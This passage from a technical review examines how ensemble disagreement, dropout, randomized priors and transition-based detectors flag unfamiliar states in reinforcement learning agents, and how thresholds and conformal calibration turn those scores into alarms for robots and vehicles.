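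Adding more networks of the same kind may not make an ensemble disagree on an unfamiliar state. Zanger's Delft dissertation, *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats ensemble variance as a kernel regression problem. A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, and in this theory of very wide networks it depends on the architecture. If a new state is very similar to familiar ones under the kernel, the ensemble's variance there is low, however many members it has.

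Zanger hypothesized that both the number of members and the quality of their diversity limit an ensemble. He tested this in distributional reinforcement learning, where networks predict a whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average. Each network can only represent distributions of a certain form, such as probabilities for a fixed list of rewards. Zanger gave the members different forms so that they would generalize differently. These ensembles had more robust uncertainty estimates and explored better, though exploring during training is a different task from detecting unfamiliar states afterwards.

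Some methods that need less computation probably share the problem. Random network distillation trains one network to copy another that has fixed random weights, and uses the copying error as the uncertainty score. Zanger shows that for infinitely wide networks this error corresponds to the variance of a deep ensemble. To the extent that this holds for real networks, the method would miss the same states as the ensemble.

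### Randomized priors

Bootstrapping, which gives each member its own random sample of the data, doesn't solve the problem either. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its only source of uncertainty is the observed data. If an agent has received a reward of zero at every step, every sample contains only zeros. All the members can then learn to predict zero everywhere, even for a shortcut the agent has never tried. Random starting weights usually leave some differences between the members' predictions, but nothing ensures that these are large enough to show that the shortcut is unfamiliar.

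Osband and colleagues therefore add the output of a fixed random network, $p_k$, to each member, as Sedlmeier and colleagues later did:

$$Q_k(s) = f_k(s) + \beta\, p_k(s)$$

Training changes only $f_k$, and $\beta$ scales the random function $p_k$. In the shortcut, $f_k$ has no data from which to learn to cancel $p_k$, so the members' different random functions can still make their outputs differ.

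A case with a single number shows how this can give the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose each member estimates one reward from $n$ measurements $y_i$, whose noise has variance 1. Member $k$ has a fixed random value $p_k$ with mean 0 and variance 1. It adds its own noise $\epsilon_{ik}$, also with variance 1, to each measurement and learns the correction $f_k$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i + \epsilon_{ik} - p_k - f_k\right)^2 + f_k^2$$

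Setting the derivative to zero gives the member's estimate:

$$p_k + f_k = \frac{p_k + \sum_i (y_i + \epsilon_{ik})}{n+1}$$

The numerator contains $n+1$ independent random terms, each with variance 1, so the variance across members is $(n+1)/(n+1)^2 = 1/(n+1)$. This is exactly the Bayesian posterior variance. It is 1 with no data, 0.1 after nine measurements and 0.01 after 99.

Osband and colleagues prove that their approach is efficient for linear models. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes from experiments on simple simulated tasks, according to a review that NIPS published with the paper. In a nonlinear network, $f_k$ may also generalize so well that it cancels $p_k$ in unfamiliar states that resemble familiar ones. Randomized priors therefore make agreement by default less likely but don't guarantee disagreement in every new state.

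### Does dropout become more certain with more data?

A Bayesian posterior narrows as data accumulate. In slides on uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, Osband objects that the dropout rate does not concentrate with the data.

A network with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the problem. Suppose it has to predict a reward that averages 10, and dropout keeps the weight with probability 0.9. The network then outputs $\theta$ in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest. Apart from the measurement noise, its expected squared error is

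$$0.9\,(10-\theta)^2 + 0.1 \cdot 10^2$$

Training makes $\theta$ equal to 10. The passes therefore have a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 3$, regardless of how many measurements there were. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior is flat, the comparison looks like this:

| Measurements | Posterior standard deviation | Dropout at rate 0.1 | Dropout at rate 0.5 |
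|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 3 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 3 | 5 |

A wider network reduces the spread but doesn't make it depend on the amount of data. With 100 equal units sharing the prediction, the standard deviation at a dropout rate of 0.1 falls to about 0.33 and stays there as data is added.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) argues that dropout is an implicit form of bootstrapping and says its uncertainty estimates are often well calibrated. But it notes that higher dropout rates increase the uncertainty, and that dropping units after training doesn't exactly reproduce training on different subsets of the data. The difference matters here because the spread of a real bootstrap of the average reward would narrow with more measurements.

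In the one-weight network, the spread is also proportional to the prediction. A familiar state with an estimated future reward of 10 would have a spread of 3, while an unfamiliar one with an estimate of 2 would have a spread of 0.6. If the critic expected less reward under the altered physics, this could help explain why dropout's value uncertainty had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the four robots in the PPO benchmark. No experiment has tested this explanation.

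Dropout can still be useful for detection, which only requires more spread in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. If $f_b$ is the output with mask $b$ and $\bar f$ is the average over masks, then

$$\mathbb{E}_b\left[(y-f_b)^2\right] = (y-\bar f)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_b(f_b)$$

Training on this error reduces the variance across masks in the states the agent visits, but nothing directly reduces it in other states. Osband's objection is therefore more serious for exploration, which requires detecting when the agent has learned enough, than for ranking states by familiarity.

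The Bayesian reply is to adjust the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout as defining an approximate posterior, so one can choose the rate that makes the approximation fit best. To match the posterior, the one-weight network would need a rate of about 0.0001 after 100 measurements and 0.000001 after 10,000. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) replaces the masks' zeros and ones with values in between during training, so that gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights.

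This answers the objection in principle, but a layer usually has one dropout rate for all states, whether the agent has seen them often or rarely. It is also unclear how much data a PPO agent has, since it discards each batch after a few updates. In experiments, the dropout agents of Sedlmeier and colleagues learned their rates and still detected unfamiliar states poorly.

### Changes that no single state reveals

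When a robot steps from carpet onto ice, its joint angles and speeds at first stay the same, so nothing in the submodels' input would make them disagree yet.

Policy disagreement depends only on the state the policy receives. If the normal and the altered world produce the same distribution of states, the disagreement scores also have the same distribution, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This holds for any number of submodels, however diverse they are.

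A delayed camera comes close to this case. Every image is real and familiar, but half a second old. Giving the policy several recent images doesn't help much, because all of them are equally late. The delay can be detected only by comparing the images with the robot's actions. For example, when the robot turns left, the picture doesn't move until half a second later. Late images would probably also lead the robot into unusual states, but an alarm at that point may come too late.

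Detectors based on *transitions* compare the predicted next state with the actual one. Suppose three networks predict that a push will bring a robot to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 m/s, but on ice it reaches only 0.4 m/s. The predictions differ by at most 0.02 m/s, while the smallest prediction error is 0.59 m/s. Comparing predictions with the outcome can therefore expose errors that all the networks share. But the detector needs the next state, so it can respond only after the agent has acted.

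### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared both kinds of detector on a simulated lunar lander, using one trained DQN agent whose average return of about 230 counts as solving the task. The lander's state consists of eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. The detectors were trained on 30 normal episodes and tested on 20 altered episodes for each of nine anomalies. Episodes lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly began at step 166. The benchmark calculated the AUROC by comparing each altered step with the same time step in a normal episode.

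| Anomaly | What changes | Best detector | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| State noise | Random noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Feature dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 |
| Correlation break | Some readings swap places in time | Time-series features | 0.999 |
| Regime switch | Readings shift and vary more | State density | 0.997 |
| Stuck actuator | An engine action repeats | State density | 0.919 |
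| Scaled dynamics | Every change of state is larger | Transition error | 0.927 |
| Gradual drift | Changes of state grow over 200 steps | Transition error | 0.869 |
| Observation delay | Readings are several steps old | Transition error | 0.697 |
| Action-conditioned dynamics | Changes are larger only when the main engine fires | Transition error | 0.636 |

Corrupted readings are easy to detect, but delays and changes tied to one action are hard even for the best detector. Detection also depends on the size of the change. Transition error had an AUROC of only 0.608 when every change of state was 15% larger than normal, compared with the 0.927 in the table when every change was 120% larger.

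These are the averages over all nine anomalies:

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error (PEDM) | Distance from the actual next state to the closest prediction | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Unusual averages, spreads and trends in recent states | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| State density | Rarity of the state among normal ones | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
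| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of several predictions of the next state | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in compressing and restoring the input | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average state, relative to normal variation | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

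At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of altered steps, ensemble disagreement would also flag 64% of normal steps, compared with 38% for transition error and about 95% for random guessing. Disagreement's false-positive rate ranged from 6% on its easiest anomaly to 94% on its hardest.

The transition-error method also uses an ensemble. PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) samples predictions from several networks and measures how far the closest prediction is from the actual next state. The disagreement detector calculates its score without using the actual next state. The results fit the ice example, but the comparison doesn't isolate this difference because the two detectors' networks are also trained somewhat differently.

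The benchmark is only indirect evidence about policy disagreement, because its ensemble predicts next states rather than actions. The networks learn from fixed recordings, which avoids the difficulties of training several PPO policies together. They also receive the agent's action as an input, which policy submodels don't. A policy ensemble could do better or worse, but it couldn't observe an action's outcome in advance either. The results also come from one agent in one environment.

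Mittag and colleagues created the delay anomaly by changing the readings in recordings of normal flights, so the agent never had to fly with late information. A real delay might make the flight unstable, which would make the delay easier to detect.

### A better ranking with a later alarm

The mean delay is the average number of steps from the start of the anomaly to the first alarm, or 334 if no alarm goes off. Transition error had the highest AUROC but took 272 steps on average, while disagreement took 132. This difference is mainly due to the threshold. Most detectors used a high percentile of their scores in normal episodes, but PEDM used the highest score in a set of normal transitions that it had not trained on.

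Suppose a detector scores 990 of 1,000 normal transitions below 2 and the other ten, perhaps hard landings, between 10 and 50. If every altered transition scores between 4 and 8, the AUROC is 0.99. The alarm goes off at the first altered transition if the threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, but never goes off if the threshold is 50.

On scaled dynamics, PEDM took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, while time-series features took 27 with a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899. On action-conditioned dynamics, PEDM never raised an alarm.

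A detector can also have a short delay by chance. The cumulative sum was the fastest detector on action-conditioned dynamics, but its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A detector that flags 5% of steps at random raises its first alarm after 20 steps on average, whether or not anything has changed, so delays are only meaningful alongside the false alarm rate.

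### Detectors that learn how states change

In their later study of *action-conditioned transition irreversibility* (ACTI), Mittag and colleagues tested 15 detectors in six environments, including HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, with ten separately trained agents in each. They set almost all the detectors' thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal scores.

ACTI uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the previous state from the next state and the action. The raw score is the difference between the log probabilities that the networks assign to what happened:

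$$i_t = \log q_{\text{forward}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_{\text{reverse}}(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The method measures how far $i_t$ is from its usual value at that time step, in units of its normal standard deviation, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

The main comparison used the four anomalies that the researchers could control properly in every environment: noise, feature dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator.

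| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.345 | 27.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.128 | 11.1 |

With comparable thresholds, PEDM raised its alarm sooner than disagreement, the reverse of the order in the earlier benchmark. Disagreement also had a much higher AUROC than before, probably in part because three of these four anomalies directly corrupt the readings and none changes the physics. It did much worse in most of the additional tests with delays and altered dynamics:

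| Environment | Anomaly | Ensemble disagreement | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Observation delay | 0.518 | 0.733 | about 0.68 |
| Lunar lander | Scaled dynamics | 0.536 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| Lunar lander | Gradual drift | 0.526 | 0.729 | 0.724 |
| Acrobot | Scaled dynamics | 0.587 | 0.948 | about 0.96 |
| Breakout | Observation delay | 0.487 | 0.540 | 0.680 |
| Breakout | Action-conditioned dynamics | 0.519 | 0.600 | 0.894 |
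| Breakout | Gradual drift | 0.772 | 0.667 | 0.808 |

On the lunar lander, disagreement was close to chance for all three changes. The drift result in Breakout, a simplified video game, is an exception. The simulated fault there altered the observations themselves, so it probably produced frames that looked strange on their own. Disagreement also beat PEDM on scaled dynamics in Breakout, by 0.843 to 0.727.

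A version of ACTI with only the forward network had about the same AUROC and raised its alarm two steps sooner, so ACTI's lead doesn't come from comparing forward and reverse predictions. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps rather than using single steps raised ACTI's AUROC by 0.040 at a medium anomaly strength, almost as much as its overall lead of 0.041 over PEDM. The ensemble's disagreement score wasn't averaged over steps. Averaging it might narrow the gap, but it couldn't detect a delay that doesn't change the individual scores.

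### Two statistics instead of a model

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, detect changes without a neural network. For each coordinate of the state, their method takes the last ten values and calculates two numbers. One is the average, and the other measures how similar the latest value is to the earlier ones:

$$k = c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the sum of squared differences between the latest value and the earlier ones, and $c$ and $\sigma$ are settings. An isolation forest then scores how unusual the two numbers are by how easily random cuts separate that pair from the others.

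Aljaafari and colleagues compared DEEDEE with PEDM but not with ensemble disagreement. When they added noise that was correlated over time to the observations, DEEDEE's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 and PEDM's from 0.50 to 0.87. They report that DEEDEE did better in all 12 of these comparisons, but their table shows it doing better in 11. It also did better in all 12 comparisons where the noise affected how the state changed. DEEDEE took about two seconds to train, and PEDM took four minutes.

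PEDM detected severe changes to Reacher, a simulated robot arm, much better than DEEDEE did. On four of the five changes, such as an extra force or an offset in the actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99, while DEEDEE had 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE did better only when the arm's mass changed, with 0.72 to PEDM's 0.56. These figures compare steps before and after the anomaly in the same episode, so they may include some of the drift that Mittag and colleagues removed by comparing equal time steps.

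Transition detectors can miss unfamiliar states too. If a robot enters a new building where the floor is the same as in training, its legs move as predicted and the transition error stays low, even if the policy can't reliably choose the right door. Mittag and colleagues built a separate score for unusual combinations of state and action to cover this gap, but adding it to ACTI didn't improve the AUROC. Their anomalies all altered sensors, actuators or dynamics, so they didn't test cases like the new building, where policy disagreement might do better.

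## How can disagreement be used as an alarm while the agent acts?

To use a disagreement score as an alarm, the system needs a threshold and a response for when the score exceeds it. A common way to choose the threshold is to run the finished policy in its normal environment, record the score at every step and take a high percentile of those scores. The steps should come from new runs, because the submodels may agree unusually well on steps they trained on.

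### How many false alarms?

If the threshold is the 99th percentile, 1% of familiar steps set off the alarm, or about ten in an episode of 1,000 steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance, almost every episode would have at least one false alarm, since the chance of having none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. But neighbouring states are alike, so a high score at one step usually means a high score at the next. If false alarms come in bursts of 20 steps, there is on average one burst every two episodes, and about 60% of familiar episodes have none.

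Counting false alarms by episode is therefore more useful. One can record the highest score in each familiar episode and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of these maxima, so that about one familiar episode in 20 has a false alarm. This threshold is higher, so the alarm may come later, as it did for the transition-error detector in OOD-RL-Bench.

The share of true alarms also depends on how common unfamiliar states are. Masksembles averaged an AUROC of 0.77 in the PPO benchmark. Suppose 1% of familiar steps set off the alarm, and the scores for familiar and unfamiliar steps follow bell curves of equal width. A detector with that AUROC would then catch about 10% of unfamiliar steps. Catching 80% would require an AUROC of about 0.99.

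| Share of steps that are unfamiliar | True alarms if the detector catches 10% | True alarms if the detector catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7% |

In the last row, 100,000 steps include 100 unfamiliar ones. The better detector raises 80 true alarms and 999 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the robot only slows down briefly, but not if every alarm calls a person.

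### Combining scores over time

Averaging the last few scores removes some of the noise, but it helps less when the scores are correlated. Averaging 20 independent scores would reduce the standard deviation by 78% compared with a single score. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring scores, 0.81 between scores two steps apart, and so on, the reduction is only about 25%. Monte Carlo dropout should benefit more from averaging than Masksembles, because part of its noise comes from drawing new masks at every step.

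Averaging also delays the alarm. If the score jumps from 1 to 3 when the robot steps onto ice and the threshold is 2, a 20-step average takes ten steps to reach it. The agent can instead sound the alarm only when, for instance, eight of the last ten scores exceed the threshold. This prevents alarms from isolated spikes but not from bursts of high scores. With either rule, one should choose the threshold by applying the same rule to the familiar runs.

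### A threshold belongs to one policy

Disagreement has no natural unit. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021), a study of a simulated truck, Hoel, Wolff and Laine note that value uncertainty scales with the rewards, so the alarm threshold must scale with them too.

Two training runs with identical settings can produce policies with different disagreement scores. Suppose one policy's scores on familiar states have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.03, which puts the 99th percentile at 0.17. A threshold set there would flag 37% of familiar steps for a second policy whose scores have the same spread but a mean of 0.16. PPO policies also differ in which states are familiar to them, and further training changes this. Each policy therefore needs its own threshold, and a new one after every update.

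### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration chooses the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a guaranteed limit. For a limit of $\alpha$, one runs $n$ familiar episodes, sorts their highest scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. If a new episode comes from the same source as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it requires at least 19 episodes. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest of all the scores, and with fewer, no finite threshold guarantees a probability of 5% or less.

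The main assumption is *exchangeability*, meaning that the joint probability of the 100 episodes doesn't depend on their order. Further training of the policy or wear in the robot's motors would violate it. The steps within an episode usually violate it too, so 99 steps from one run can't replace 99 episodes. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 episodes, the rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points around that average.

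The guarantee covers only false alarms. Random scores would also satisfy it but would miss about 95% of unfamiliar episodes.

The guarantee still holds if an alarm switches the robot to a backup controller, because the agent behaves as it did in the calibration runs until the first alarm. After that, the backup controller may take the robot into states the policy rarely visits, and this alone may keep disagreement high. The system therefore needs a separate rule for returning control to the policy.

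### Slowing down without a threshold

A robot can also become gradually more careful as disagreement rises. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained networks to predict whether a drone would collide, given a small camera image and a planned sequence of velocities. They used 50 networks in simulation and five on real robots, trained each on its own random sample of the data, and also used dropout.

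Each network outputs a number $f$, which the logistic function $L$ turns into a probability. The planner uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate:

$$\tilde P = L\left(\mathbb{E}[f] + \lambda \operatorname{std}(f)\right)$$

It multiplies this estimate by a penalty that grows with the square of the drone's speed. If the mean of $f$ is −2 and $\lambda$ is 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a collision probability of 0.18, and a standard deviation of 3 gives 0.73, about four times as much. The drone then has to halve its speed to keep the expected penalty the same.

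Such a rule might work only by slowing the drone everywhere. To test this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the disagreement term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and worsened the drone's performance. A constant of 100 made training much safer, but the drone fell far short of its target speed. Disagreement gave a better balance between safety and performance, which is good evidence that it reflected something about the drone's surroundings.

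On a real drone, the method substantially reduced crashes during training, especially at high speed, although the drone took longer to approach its target speed. A model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but with only two training runs per setting, that difference could be due to chance.

### Steering away from uncertainty

Slowing down is not always safe, for example on a motorway. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore made a simulated robot choose a different direction. Five networks with 20 dropout passes each gave 100 predictions of the collision probability $P$ for each of 11 possible movements. Computing 100 predictions took 32 milliseconds on average. The robot chose the movement with the lowest cost:

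$$200\operatorname{Var}(P) + 25\,\mathbb{E}[P] + 2\,t_{\text{goal}}$$

Here $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. A variance of 0.05 adds 10 to the cost, as much as raising the predicted collision probability by 0.4. This method needs no threshold, but the weight of 200 has a similar effect because it determines how large a detour the robot will make to avoid uncertainty.

The researchers trained the robot to avoid one moving obstacle and then altered its observations. They compared it with a robot trained without the variance term.

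| Change to the observations | Total variance over all movements | Collisions compared with the other robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | Similar |
| Random noise | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Obstacle's velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Obstacle's position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The variance increased with every change, but the test with missing observations shows that detecting a change doesn't necessarily prevent collisions. More importantly, the variance did not rise significantly when obstacles that had cooperated in training stopped cooperating. The abstract claims that the policy "cautiously avoids pedestrians that exhibit unseen behavior", but the results support this only for faulty observations, not for unusual behaviour.

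Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. Cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines while they are far away, so the uncooperative ones may not have been new to the network. Dropout may also have underestimated the uncertainty.

### Switching to a simple controller

Hoel and colleagues used uncertainty thresholds on a simulated truck that had to cross a road with moving traffic by repeatedly choosing to stop, cruise or go. Ten networks with randomized priors each estimated the distribution of future rewards for each action. The average spread within the distributions measured how random the outcome was, and the spread between the networks' mean estimates measured disagreement. If either exceeded its threshold, a backup controller stopped the truck before the intersection. If the truck was already too close to stop, the backup controller followed the agent's choice, so the alarm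 had no effect.

These are the results in ordinary traffic, averaged over five training runs:

| Limit on the outcome's standard deviation | Limit on disagreement | Collisions | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| 1.5 | None | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |
| 1.0 | None | 0.0% | 71.1 s |

Adding the limit on disagreement removed the remaining collisions and added only 1.7 seconds. Tightening the other limit also removed them, but added 24 seconds. Hoel and colleagues suggest that these collisions may have involved situations that were rare in training. However, the 0.3% difference is only three collisions in the 1,000 test episodes.

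They also tested the agent in faster traffic, where the other cars drove at up to 25 m/s, compared with up to 15 m/s in training. Without a limit on disagreement, collisions increased significantly. With a strict enough limit, a version of the agent that measured only disagreement had almost no collisions, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting after 100 seconds. Stopping was safe here because the truck had a place to wait, which a drone or a walking robot may not have.

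Changing the limits doesn't require retraining the agent. But Hoel and colleagues tried several values rather than deriving them from a target false-alarm rate, so anyone who used the method would still have to calibrate the limits.

### Rejecting a robot's next skill

An alarm can also go off before the robot moves. In Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a language model proposes a sequence of skills for a robot arm, such as picking up a box or pushing it under a rack. Each skill has an ensemble of value networks that estimate its chance of success. The planner rejects a skill if

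$$\operatorname{Var}_i\left[Q_i(s_t, a_t)\right] \ge \epsilon_{\text{skill}}$$

where $s_t$ is the predicted state at that point in the plan and $\epsilon_{\text{skill}}$ is a separate threshold for each skill. This catches proposals such as putting down a dish that the robot isn't holding. A value network never trained on that situation may still predict success with high confidence. The chapter adapts a paper from 2023, so the method is older than the dissertation.

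A false alarm does relatively little harm here, because the planner can usually choose another skill. It is hard to tell how much the rejections help, though, since all the planners in the comparison used them.

Agia also describes a planner that discards a fixed number of the most uncertain plans in each round. This method needs no threshold, but it always rejects some plans, even if every plan is familiar, and it can keep an unfamiliar plan if the others are even more uncertain.

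For robots that are already moving, the dissertation presents Sentinel, a monitor that needs only successful runs for calibration. One part checks whether a policy's successive action plans agree where they overlap in time. Another uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is making progress. The two run in parallel because erratic movement needs a faster response than a stall. Together they detected over 97% of failures. The evaluation scores whole episodes, so even one alarm in a successful run counts as an error, which avoids the problem of judging an alarm by its false-alarm rate per step.

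### Do large policies need several copies?

Four copies of a network with 64 units per layer need little compute, but copies of a large robot policy need much more. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small addition to one such policy could replace an ensemble of two.

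The addition, called an uncertainty head, compares the policy's internal representation $z$ of a new observation with stored representations $Z$ from its training demonstrations. It uses the similarity measure $k(z,z') = \exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The score is

$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z)$$

where $K$ contains the similarities between the stored representations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With a single stored observation, this becomes $1 - k^2/(1+\lambda)$. The score is almost 0 for an identical observation, about 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for a completely different one. Fitting the head doesn't change the policy or require any gradient training.

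Keller and colleagues used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, on ten simulated household tasks. They ranked 500 starting situations by uncertainty and referred the most uncertain to a stronger supervisor policy. They measured the gain in success on a scale where random referral scores 0 and the best possible ranking in hindsight scores 1. One head takes the representation of the images, instruction and robot state as input, and the other takes a later layer close to the action output.

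| Score | Correlation with task failure | Referral gain, all situations | Referral gain within tasks | GPU minutes for 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input head | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Action head | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 8.9 |
| Disagreement of two policies | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 38.8 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.82 | 0.52 | n/a | n/a |

The heads matched the ensemble, and preparing their scores took much less compute. The policy could handle 26% of situations itself with the input head, 30% with the action head and 21% with the ensemble while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the supervisor's. Over 15 rounds of further training, the input head took about 15 GPU minutes and the ensemble about 15 GPU hours, mostly to train the second policy.

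The parity is less impressive given the last row of the table, where counting a task's training demonstrations did as well as any score. The test therefore mainly measured whether a score could separate trained tasks from untrained ones. Within a single task, none of the scores helped much. The "correlation with task failure", which Keller and colleagues call calibration, doesn't mean the scores are accurate failure probabilities or come with a suitable threshold.

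A second experiment created larger differences within tasks by changing the inputs, for example by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. The referral gain within tasks was 0.40 for the input head, 0.46 for the action head and 0.40 for the ensemble. The supervisor had trained on these kinds of change, so it was well prepared to help. With the wrist camera blacked out, it succeeded 50% of the time, while the original policy never succeeded. Referral can't help when a change makes both policies fail, even if the score detects the change reliably.

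The scores also differed in what they missed. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 cm, the AUROC was 0.50 for the input head, 0.62 for the ensemble, and 1.00 for a third head that read only the robot's state. Several small heads on different inputs may therefore be more useful than another copy of the whole policy, and they could show an operator which input to check.

For large policies that learn from demonstrations, these results make a second copy of the policy hard to justify if its only purpose is to measure uncertainty. A larger ensemble might still do better, since disagreement between only two policies can be a noisy measure, but every extra member would require more computation. The heads, however, can't detect a difference that the policy's internal representation has already lost.

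There is less evidence for using either score as a live alarm. In a separate test of changes made during a run, the average AUROC was 0.80 for the input head, 0.79 for the action head and 0.76 for the ensemble. But every referral took place before the robot started moving, and the supervisor began from the same position as the original policy. Keller and colleagues did not measure false alarms per episode or test a handover in the middle of a task, when the supervisor might have to take over with a cup already slipping. They also tested only one policy design, in simulation.
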